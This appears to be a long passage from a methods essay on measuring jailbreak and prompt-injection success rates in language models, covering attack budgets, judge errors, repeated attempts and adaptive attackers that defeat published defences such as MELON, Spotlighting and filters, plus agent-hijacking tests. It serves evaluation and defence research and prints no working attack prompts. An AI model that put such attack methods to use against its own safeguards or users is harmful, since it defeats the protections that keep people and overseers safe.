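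The paper proposes a reporting standard for any jailbreak with adjustable settings. Authors would list the variants they tried and give the ASR of each, the best and mean ASR, and the any-attack rate, which the paper calls Union Coverage. They would also report a Variant Sensitivity Measure, defined as

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

This measure is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral, where the best variant succeeds about five times as often as the average one. Because it depends on the mean, adding useless variants raises it without changing the risk. Union Coverage is the more valuable part of the proposal. Readers can't calculate it from a table of success rates, because it depends on which goals each variant succeeded on. Researchers who tried several variants already have that information, so publishing it takes little extra work.

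The gap also appears with attacks that have little in common. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for image-reading models, using eleven attacks and 100 goals. With the best single filter, the average attack succeeded 17% to 20% of the time, but the any-attack rate was 66% on one model and 82% on the other. Strengthening a different defence lowered the mean from 23.5% to 22.0%, while the any-attack rate rose from 81% to 83%. That rise is only two goals, well within the experiment's noise, so it may not be real, but the number of broken goals clearly didn't fall with the mean.

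### Equal attack sets and equal budgets

Both rates are lower bounds on how vulnerable a system is to attackers with the same access, since an untried attack might do better. Adding an attack to a fixed set of results can't lower either rate. Suppose 20 attacks each succeed independently on 10% of goals. The any-attack rate is then 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% with five of these attacks and 88% with all 20. A system tested thoroughly can therefore look much worse than an identical one tested carelessly, and these rates are comparable between systems only if both face the same attacks with the same budget.

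*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists unfair computing budgets, incompatible measures and incorrect implementations among the common faults in research on adversarial attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much budgets can matter. Against the model Vicuna, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and cut the rewriting attack to a single search, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The number of responses can't explain the whole reversal, because the change also affected how the rewriting attack searched. But a tester who ran one system under the first set-up and another under the second could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which was safer.

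A long list of attacks isn't necessarily a strong test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against running many nearly identical attacks and recommends a shorter, more varied list. Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model preparing one of their eleven attacks had refused to write 26 of the 100 prompts and left refusal messages in their place. Those 26 items could only count as failures, which made every defence look slightly better than it was. Removing the attack changed the any-attack rates by zero to six points. Running each attack on an undefended system first, and reading a few of the prompts, would catch many such faults.

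### Why the strongest attack looks stronger than it is

The selection bias that affects the worst harm category also affects the strongest attack. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and are each tested on 50 goals, the highest observed success rate will average about 18.5%, as with 20 equal categories, assuming independent outcomes. With only five attacks, it would average about 15%, which is another reason to use equal sets.

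van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the general result. The largest of several noisy averages is, on average, too high unless the option that is truly best is certain to come out on top. If M is the number of attacks, and their results are independent, the bias is at most

√( (M − 1)/M × the sum of the variances of the M measured ASRs )

Each variance is inversely proportional to the number of goals, so quadrupling the number of goals halves this limit. The running example has no such bias because A's one working attack always has the highest success rate, and B's attacks all achieve the same goals, so none of them can outscore the others by chance.

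The any-attack rate doesn't have this particular bias either. It takes the maximum across attacks for each goal and then averages across goals, so the tester never selects an attack for its high measured average. It estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds on a random goal when each attack in the set is tried once.

As with categories, the remedy is to rerun the winning attack on fresh goals. In the example with 20 equal attacks, the rerun would average 10%, the correct figure. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this kind of inflation in systems that repeatedly propose new versions and keep a high scorer. The reported gain exceeded the gain on 300 separate items by an average of 10.8 points when selection used 16 test items, and by 1.8 points when it used 256.

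A rerun can underestimate the strongest attack's success rate, because the tester may have picked the wrong attack. Suppose one attack truly succeeds 20% of the time and the other 19 succeed 10% of the time. On 50 goals, the best observed ASR averages about 22%. The strongest attack fails to come first about two times in five, so a rerun of the winner averages only about 16%. The uncorrected maximum is closer to the true 20%. van Hasselt proves that choosing on one sample and measuring on another never overestimates the maximum on average, and that the error of this method can be larger than the error it was meant to fix.

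Which error is worse depends on the claim. Someone presenting a new attack as powerful should rerun it, since the first result tends to overstate its success rate. An estimate that tends to be too low is more dangerous for someone claiming that a system is secure. A sensible compromise is to test the top three or four attacks on the fresh goals instead of only the winner. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied the same bias in language model rankings and found that correcting the scores reduced the inflation, but near-tied models stayed hard to rank. Near-ties matter less here, because two attacks with almost the same success rate give almost the same strongest-attack rate.

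To compare two systems, a tester can use one set of goals to find the strongest attack on each, run those attacks on a second set, and apply McNemar's test to the second set's results. The two systems may then face different attacks, which is appropriate because an attacker would also choose an attack for each system.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their whole experiment on 100 new goals without adjusting any settings. None of the 32 comparisons between old and new goals showed a significant difference after correction. The new goals were slightly easier to attack, so the exact rates differed. But the defence that had reduced the any-attack rate in all ten combinations of filter and model did so again.

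### When the judge is wrong

Fresh goals don't help if the judge makes the same mistakes on them. As before, if α is the true success rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge counts as successes, then

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, with α at 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both systems, the expected ASRs of 60% and 46% imply these error rates:

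| | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90% | 30% | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60% |
| Second system | 76% | 16% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46% |

With 200 items per system, a typical result would be 120 successes on one system and 92 on the other. The two-proportion test gives z = 2.81 and a p-value of 0.005, even though the systems are equally secure.

Real judges do treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. A tester who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

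α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems above. To estimate the error rates, people must label a random sample of each system's responses, including some the judge counted as failures.

Taking a maximum amplifies false positives. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of unsuccessful responses as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among K unsuccessful responses to a goal is 1 − 0.99^K, or 18% for 20 responses and 63% for 100. A system that resisted every attack would therefore have an expected any-attack rate of 18% with 20 attacks. Its strongest-attack rate would average only about 4% on 50 goals, because the errors would be spread across the attacks.

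Errors that concentrate on one kind of attack are more of a problem for the strongest-attack rate, since the "strongest" attack may then be the one that best fools the judge. This seems to have happened in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the October 2026 study that ran eight attacks on three models with 50 goals each. These are the success rates of three of the attacks, over all 150 combinations of goal and model, according to three judges:

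| Judge | Low-resource languages | DeepInception | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for refusal phrases | 96.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 2.7% | 37.3% | 52.7% |

Two judges ranked attacks in low-resource languages (those with little text for training models) first of the eight, while Qwen3 ranked them last. On Llama 2 alone, a tester who looked for refusal phrases would report this attack as the strongest, with a 92% success rate. Qwen3 scored the same attack at 2% and ranked DeepInception first, at 30%.

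The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker, so the 96.0% is almost certainly far too high. The 2.7% may not be exact either, because nobody had checked Qwen3's accuracy as a judge for this study. Qwen3 had also written the prompts for the persuasion attack, which it then rated the most successful of the eight.

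People can remove most false positives from a maximum by reading fairly few responses. The strongest attack on 50 goals has at most 50 apparent successes to check. For the any-attack rate, the reader can stop at the first genuine success for each goal. Missed successes are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the apparent failures. A second judge can help with both. Zhang and colleagues had another model score the same responses. It was consistently more lenient but ranked the defences in the same order for every filter.

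### Can one freak result decide the comparison?

A single lucky response or judge's mistake has a limited effect on a reported maximum, although this risk is a common objection to reporting one. Both rates average over goals, so with 50 goals one false success can raise either rate by at most two percentage points. Many small errors can add up, as the calculations above show, but rerunning attacks and reading the responses can correct much of this.

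The objection is more interesting when one unusual attack works consistently and the others fail. Zhang and colleagues tested two additions to their filters, one that decodes disguised requests and one that also screens the text before decoding. The decoding step did not significantly improve the any-attack rate in any of ten combinations of filter and model, while the extra screening did in eight. When they left out CodeAttack, decoding brought a significant improvement in nine combinations and the extra screening in only two. Leaving out any other attack made much less difference.

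Readers should know that the conclusion depends so heavily on one attack, and the paper states this plainly. CodeAttack still belongs in the set because it is a published method that an attacker could use. Testers can fairly exclude an attack that the threat model rules out, such as one that needs access to the model's internals, but they should decide this before seeing the results.

Leaving out one attack at a time is still useful because it shows what the strongest-attack rate would be if that attack were blocked. In the running example, removing A's one successful attack reduces its strongest-attack rate from 100% to 0%, while B stays at 10% whichever attack is removed. If A's developer can block that attack completely, A becomes the better system against this set. Blocking only the exact wording in the test set would improve the score just as much, but an attacker might get around it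 by changing a few words.

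## Allowing for repeated attempts

Language model output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may work if it is run again. Most of the rates discussed so far come from a single attempt at each item. For an attacker who can retry easily, the relevant figure is success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a goal succeeds. The safety ranking of two systems can reverse when the attacker gets 100 attempts instead of one.

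### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At first this grows almost in proportion to k. With p at 2%, five attempts succeed 9.6% of the time, and 35 succeed slightly more than half the time. The figure reaches 95% after about 3/p attempts, or 150 here. (This is the rule of three again, used in the other direction.)

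Goals differ, so a tester has to apply the formula to each goal's own probability p_g and then average over the G goals:

ASR(k) = (1/G) Σ_g [ 1 − (1 − p_g)^k ]

Using the average probability in the formula instead overestimates the success rate whenever the probability differs between goals and k is above 1. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success on every goal, 20 attempts per goal achieve 64% of the goals. If each attempt has a 10% chance on half the goals and no chance on the rest, the average is still 5%, but 20 attempts per goal achieve only 44%, because many of the later attempts go to goals that have already been achieved or never will be.

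### Two systems that swap places

In another invented example, system C fails 2% of the time on every goal, while system D fails 20% of the time on a fifth of the goals and never on the others.

| Attempts per goal | C: share of goals that fall | D: share of goals that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 20.0% |

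With one attempt per goal, the attack success rate against D is twice the rate against C. With ten attempts the rates are nearly equal, and with 100 attackers achieve most of their goals against C, while the rate against D has stopped rising. As attempts increase, the rate against a system approaches the share of goals that attackers have any chance of achieving, which is 100% for C and 20% for D.

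Suppose a tester tries 1,000 goals once on each system. In a typical result, attacks succeed only on C for 19 goals, only on D for 39 and on both for one. The plain McNemar statistic is 20²/58 = 6.9, with a p-value of about 0.009 in favour of C. With ten attempts per goal, the same test would probably show no significant difference, and with 100 it would overwhelmingly favour D. Each test would correctly compare success rates for its number of attempts, but only the last is much use to someone worried about an attacker who keeps trying.

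The tester therefore has to take k from the threat model, before seeing any results. Bans and detection limit how long an attacker can continue, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability q, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / ( p + q(1 − p) )

When q is 5%, the attacker achieves 29% of goals against C and 17% against D. When q is 20%, the figures are 9% and 11%, so C is the better system again. The two systems are equal when q is about 14%. This assumes that a banned attacker stays banned, which is optimistic if new accounts are free.

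Once the tester has chosen k, McNemar's test can compare the two systems goal by goal, just as it does for the any-attack rate.

### What system cards count as an attempt

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model did in testing, and some now give attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) charts prompt injection results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

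If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. The real curve flattens much sooner, so the vulnerability must be concentrated in some of the test cases. A simple pattern like system D's fits well. If attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on 63% of the cases and never on the other 37%, the three rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three rates are enough to rule out equal odds for every case, but they can't establish the shape of the distribution, and under a different one the success rate might keep rising after 100 attempts.

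This test used strong attacks. The security company Gray Swan took them from a contest in which thousands of experts refined attacks against leading models, and kept those that worked on several models. The card doesn't specify whether the 100 attempts repeat one attack or use different ones. If they differ, the result is partly an any-attack rate.

By the time of Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic had dropped this benchmark because its models were close to the maximum score. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they worked on several models, and the card defines its rates as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within k attempts. Here are some of the results, with the rate that equal, independent odds would produce:

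| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if odds were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

All three fall short of the equal-odds figure, GPT 5.6 Sol by the most. Opus 5's 0.2% is rounded and could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, but even 0.15% would give an equal-odds figure of 2.2%. Sol's attack success rate is roughly 15 times Opus 5's at one attempt and ten times at 15 attempts, so the ratio between two models also depends on k, although their order doesn't change here.

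The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 don't show that the risk has fallen thirtyfold, because the attacks are different and one attacker had 100 attempts while the other had 15. Comparisons with other companies' models are further complicated because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection evaluation.

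The Opus 5 card also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts its attacks to the scenarios and makes 200 attempts at each. It gives both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in coding tasks and 0.54% succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen. But the coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of 14. A reader who saw only the rates per attempt would think the two settings were about equally risky.

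Extra safeguards can also look better per attempt than per scenario. Adding detectors for injected instructions lowered the success rate per attempt against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41% in coding, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. In a similar case from the Opus 4.5 card, safeguards cut the one-attempt rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14.2% to 9.1% in computer use with extended thinking, while the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. These increases are small enough to be noise, and there is no reason to think the safeguards did harm. Still, the results show that cutting the per-attempt rate by a third may do little to stop an attacker who has 200 attempts.

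The denominator changes even within the Opus 4.5 card. Its browser test gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment and calculated the rate over only the attacks the model encountered, because models that took a different route through the web pages missed some of them. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model resists the attacks it encounters, but the result isn't the probability that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds.

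Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

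### Best of 392 against a single sample

Unequal numbers of attempts can also decide a comparison between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one published comparison for counting 392 responses from one method against a single response from another. It reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, GCG, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation took eight responses at each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps of optimisation, but only one response to its final prompt counted.

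If each response has a 1% chance of achieving a goal, 392 responses have a 98% chance of achieving it at least once, so the 89% could largely reflect the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have credited GCG with a success if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate versions had succeeded. They claim only that the published figures can't show whether GCG would have won.

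They then reran the experiment with 49 responses for each of 100 requests at every setting. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at nearly all settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly offset each other in the average, but the small chances added up over 49 tries. This is the same difference as between C and D, but within one model. A defender who checked only the single-response rate would have seen no effect from a setting that made the model much easier to break.

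Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no attack method, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses very random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. That study's baseline for plain requests, with one response each, was 31%.

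The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 responses, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also fairly harmless. Still, the result strongly supports the paper's recommendation that anyone presenting a new attack measured over k tries should show that it beats k tries of the plain request.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

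Running 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. They can measure each goal's success rate p in, say, 100 attempts and estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this fails for the goals that matter most. If a goal's true success rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail, which makes the estimate zero for any k. The actual chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

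For k no larger than the number of attempts already made, researchers in code generation have a better estimator. If c of n attempts succeeded, it is

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, it gives 78%, compared with 67% from the obvious method. It can't go beyond n, however.

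SABER, the method that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose for larger k, assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over such a distribution gives, for large k,

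ASR(k) ≈ 1 − [ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) ] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The share of goals still standing shrinks as a power of k, and α sets the speed. It describes how the goals are distributed near zero: a small α means that many of them are almost unbreakable, so the curve rises slowly. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

SABER first finds the α and β that best explain how often each goal fell in the first n attempts. The version that worked best then starts from the measured rate at n attempts:

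ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of goals survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, then (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.5, so around 20% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals from HarmBench, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. When predicting the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the obvious method by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the 12 individual results. SABER's largest error was about six points. In one case, SABER used ten attempts per goal to predict the rate at 50 attempts to within 0.3 points, while the obvious method's prediction was 23 points too low.

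The experiments also include a real case like C and D. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes random changes to the text of a request started behind a trained attack model called ADV-LLM, but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A defender relying on a pairwise test of single attempts would have wrongly treated ADV-LLM as the greater threat.

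SABER is reliable only where its assumptions hold. It uses a Beta distribution, which assumes that every goal can eventually be achieved, so the predicted success rate always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. For system D, a Beta distribution that matches the rates at 1 and 100 attempts has an α of about 0.044 and predicts 28% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is still 20%. This error is at least cautious, because it overstates the risk.

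*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found errors in the other direction. Many of its goals were still unbroken after 100 attempts, so it added a group of unbreakable goals to the Beta model. For one combination of attack and defence, the fitted model gave success rates of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% at 100 attempts on three target models, but the measured rates were 67.0%, 22.0% and 15.0%. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already measured at 100. The paper attributes this to a mix of goals that one Beta curve can't reproduce, in which some were broken on nearly every attempt and a long tail only rarely. SABER's preferred version would have avoided forecasts below the measured rates, because it starts from the measured rate, but it would still have taken its α from a poorly fitting curve.

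There is also little evidence of how well SABER works on well-defended systems. In all 12 of Feng and colleagues' combinations, attacks succeeded on at least 72% of goals within 1,000 attempts. If only 0.2% of attempts succeeded against a model, SABER would have far fewer successes to extrapolate from. The method also treats the attacker, model and judge as a single process, so it extrapolates the judge's mistakes too, and it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. It seems best suited to ranking ordinary models under a fixed attack, with its predictions checked against a few hundred attempts on some of the goals.

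### Counting only attacks that work every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) take the opposite view. They argue that published jailbreaks often fail when others try to reproduce them, and that counting any success inflates the results. Their measure counts an attack prompt as successful only if all k verdicts on it are "harmful". If the verdicts are independent and each is "harmful" with probability p, the prompt counts as successful with probability p^k. A prompt that works half the time would then have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

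The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. If an attack had to succeed twice in two attempts, the rate would be 0.04% on C and 0.8% on D. D would look 20 times worse, because requiring repeated success favors a system like C, whose weaknesses are spread thinly over many goals.

In tests of four attack methods on five models, using ten verdicts from the judge instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in every configuration. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts and not from the models under test.

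That makes the result a useful warning about random judges, but weaker evidence that the attacks themselves are unreliable. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts. Requiring unanimous verdicts creates errors too. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time, there is only a 35% chance that ten independent verdicts will all label it harmful. It seems better to remove the judge's randomness and then check its verdicts against human labels.

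The researchers also applied the rule while generating attacks, accepting a prompt only if it produced a harmful response on all k fresh tries. When they raised k from 1 to 10, the share of prompts that later passed all ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This version of the rule does concern the target model. It would suit a developer who needs a regression test that fails for the same reason every time, or a researcher who wants to know whether a published prompt's results can be reproduced.

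Some attackers need consistency too. Someone who can get only one malicious email in front of an assistant wants an attack that works the first time, and would do better against D if their goal is one of D's weak ones. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot can usually discard 99 refusals and keep the one useful reply, so success within 100 attempts describes that risk much better. But if they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, a single success among 100 responses may be of little use.

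## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies the defence, sees which attempts fail and changes method in response, instead of repeating the same attack. Most published tests leave this attacker out because they use a static attack set, whose author chose the attacks before seeing the defence.

### Why the interval from a static test doesn't apply

A confidence interval allows for luck in which attacks the tester happened to draw from some larger population. Call that population P. If p(S, a) is again the share of goals that attack a achieves against system S, an interval from a static test estimates

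static rate = average of p(S, a) over attacks drawn from P

An adaptive attacker draws from a different population, Q(S), which depends on the system. Attacks get into Q(S) because they work on S, or because the attacker has reason to expect that they will. The attacker's success rate is

adaptive rate = average of p(S, a) over attacks drawn from Q(S)

Static results contain no information about the gap between these two averages. Testing more items narrows the interval around the static rate but doesn't change the gap. Clustering by attack doesn't help either, because it accounts only for other attacks drawn from P, not for attacks designed to beat S.

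As shown earlier, a test set that misses the one kind of attack that works on A gives A an ASR of 0% and makes it look safer than B. But suppose one in 20 of the ideas an attacker might try works on A. An attacker who tries a new idea after each failure has a 51% chance of finding a working one within 14 tries and a 95% chance within 59, and can then use it to achieve every goal.

### How to run an adaptive test

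The tester first decides what the attacker can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access: the model's internals, its outputs with their probabilities, and its outputs alone. The tester also decides what the attacker knows about the defence, which can change the result a lot. One defence they tested, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless substitute request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Their automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs tend to leak.

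The tester then sets a budget in queries, hours or money. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario in their automated search. In the search, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidates, scores them and uses the best to propose more. The attacker can be a person, a language model or an optimisation algorithm.

Apparent successes need careful checking, because a search will exploit mistakes in the scoring as readily as weaknesses in the defence. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues' attacker learned to raise its score with a trick that revealed nothing about the defence's security. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models from different companies re-judge every apparent success and counted only those that at least four confirmed. For one combination of attack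 and model, just 15.5% survived. (This removes false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the first judge missed.)

After the search, the tester should rerun the final attack on fresh goals, as with the strongest attack in a fixed set. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid because the attack no longer changes, but it applies only to that attack on that system.

The tester also needs a stopping rule, such as stopping when the budget runs out or after a set number of queries without progress. Developers testing their own defence have an incentive to stop early. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a developer who stopped at 20 would have missed many of the successes.

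The earlier method for comparing the strongest attacks on two systems also works here, with a separate search against each system and the same access and budget for both. But one search per system is weak evidence for a general claim. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search, and all the goals in a run share whatever that run found, so they in effect form one cluster. Repeating the search from scratch several times would show how much of the difference between two systems is due to luck in the search.

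### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences worked by rewording the prompt, training the model on example attacks, adding a filter, or relying on information hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked them using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and people. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

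The original papers mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defences that reword the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under static attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones.

The 1% figure comes from applying Spotlighting to a model that its developers had also trained to resist injections. The benchmark had 80 cases, and one success in 80 gives a 95% Wilson interval from 0.2% to 6.7%. The search attack succeeded against the same system in 99% of cases.

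Detailed results for two other models show how little a static comparison can reveal:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
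| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so a pairwise test would have found no difference between any two setups. The adaptive attack's success rate ranged from 47% to 81% across the same setups. On Gemini, MELON cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to 0%. With 80 paired cases, an exact McNemar test on that difference gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁷, but MELON cut the adaptive attack's success rate by only 11 percentage points.

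The table also qualifies the headline result. The search didn't take Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching above 95% on GPT-5 Mini, and some defences did reduce the adaptive rate there. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would break that model too, but they didn't test this. (The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that its filter makes impossible.)

As a group, people did better than the automated search. Of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

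The contest also shows how poorly an average success rate can describe this kind of attacker. In the MELON challenge on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. The rate fell about 28-fold, but most submissions came from people who never found a good attack, and every challenge in the contest was eventually beaten by someone.

### Agent hijacking and newer models

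A US government experiment found a similar result for a model upgrade. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for the upgraded model. The strongest known attack had succeeded against it 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

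The 81% figure is fairly convincing because the team developed the attacks on a random subset of user tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the remaining tasks. Picking the strongest of several new attacks may have inflated the figure slightly, but it couldn't account for a 70-point rise. The same attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly which environment the agent was working in.

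Franco's June 2026 study tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5 (0.04%). An adaptive method, in which a language model revises its prompts in response to the target's answers, achieved 8.5% of the goals on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5.

The static percentages are of attempts, with six attempts per goal, while the adaptive percentages are of goals, with several prompts for each. The gap is still large when both are measured by goal, because the static attacks achieved at most 1.0% of goals on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, even if every static success was on a different goal.

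An attack can be dangerous without adapting to the defence. A single persuasive rewrite of the request, with no feedback from the target, succeeded on 0.4% of goals against Fable 5 but 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The adaptive method reached 8.8% on Fable 5.1, so it added little. The comparison between versions is less certain because a different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that this difference probably can't explain why the gap between versions is so much larger for persuasion than for adaptive search.

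### What a successful attack proves

An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on a system's vulnerability, so a pairwise test compares two lower bounds, which don't determine which system is weaker. If testers find attacks that achieve 30% of goals on one system and 60% on another, the true maximums could still be 90% and 60%. A significant difference shows that this attacker, with this budget, did better against the second system. That is useful evidence if the attacker resembles those in the threat model and searched both systems equally thoroughly.

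A tester should also keep the static results, because an adaptive search can do worse than the attacks it started from. This happened with several weak defences in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), because the method had to return a new attack even when an old one worked better. The best lower bound on the worst-case success rate is the highest rate from any attack the tester tried, static or adaptive.

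### What failed attacks prove

When all n independent attempts fail, the rule of three used earlier for harm categories gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the attack success rate. The bound holds only for attacks from the same distribution as the ones that failed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.02%.

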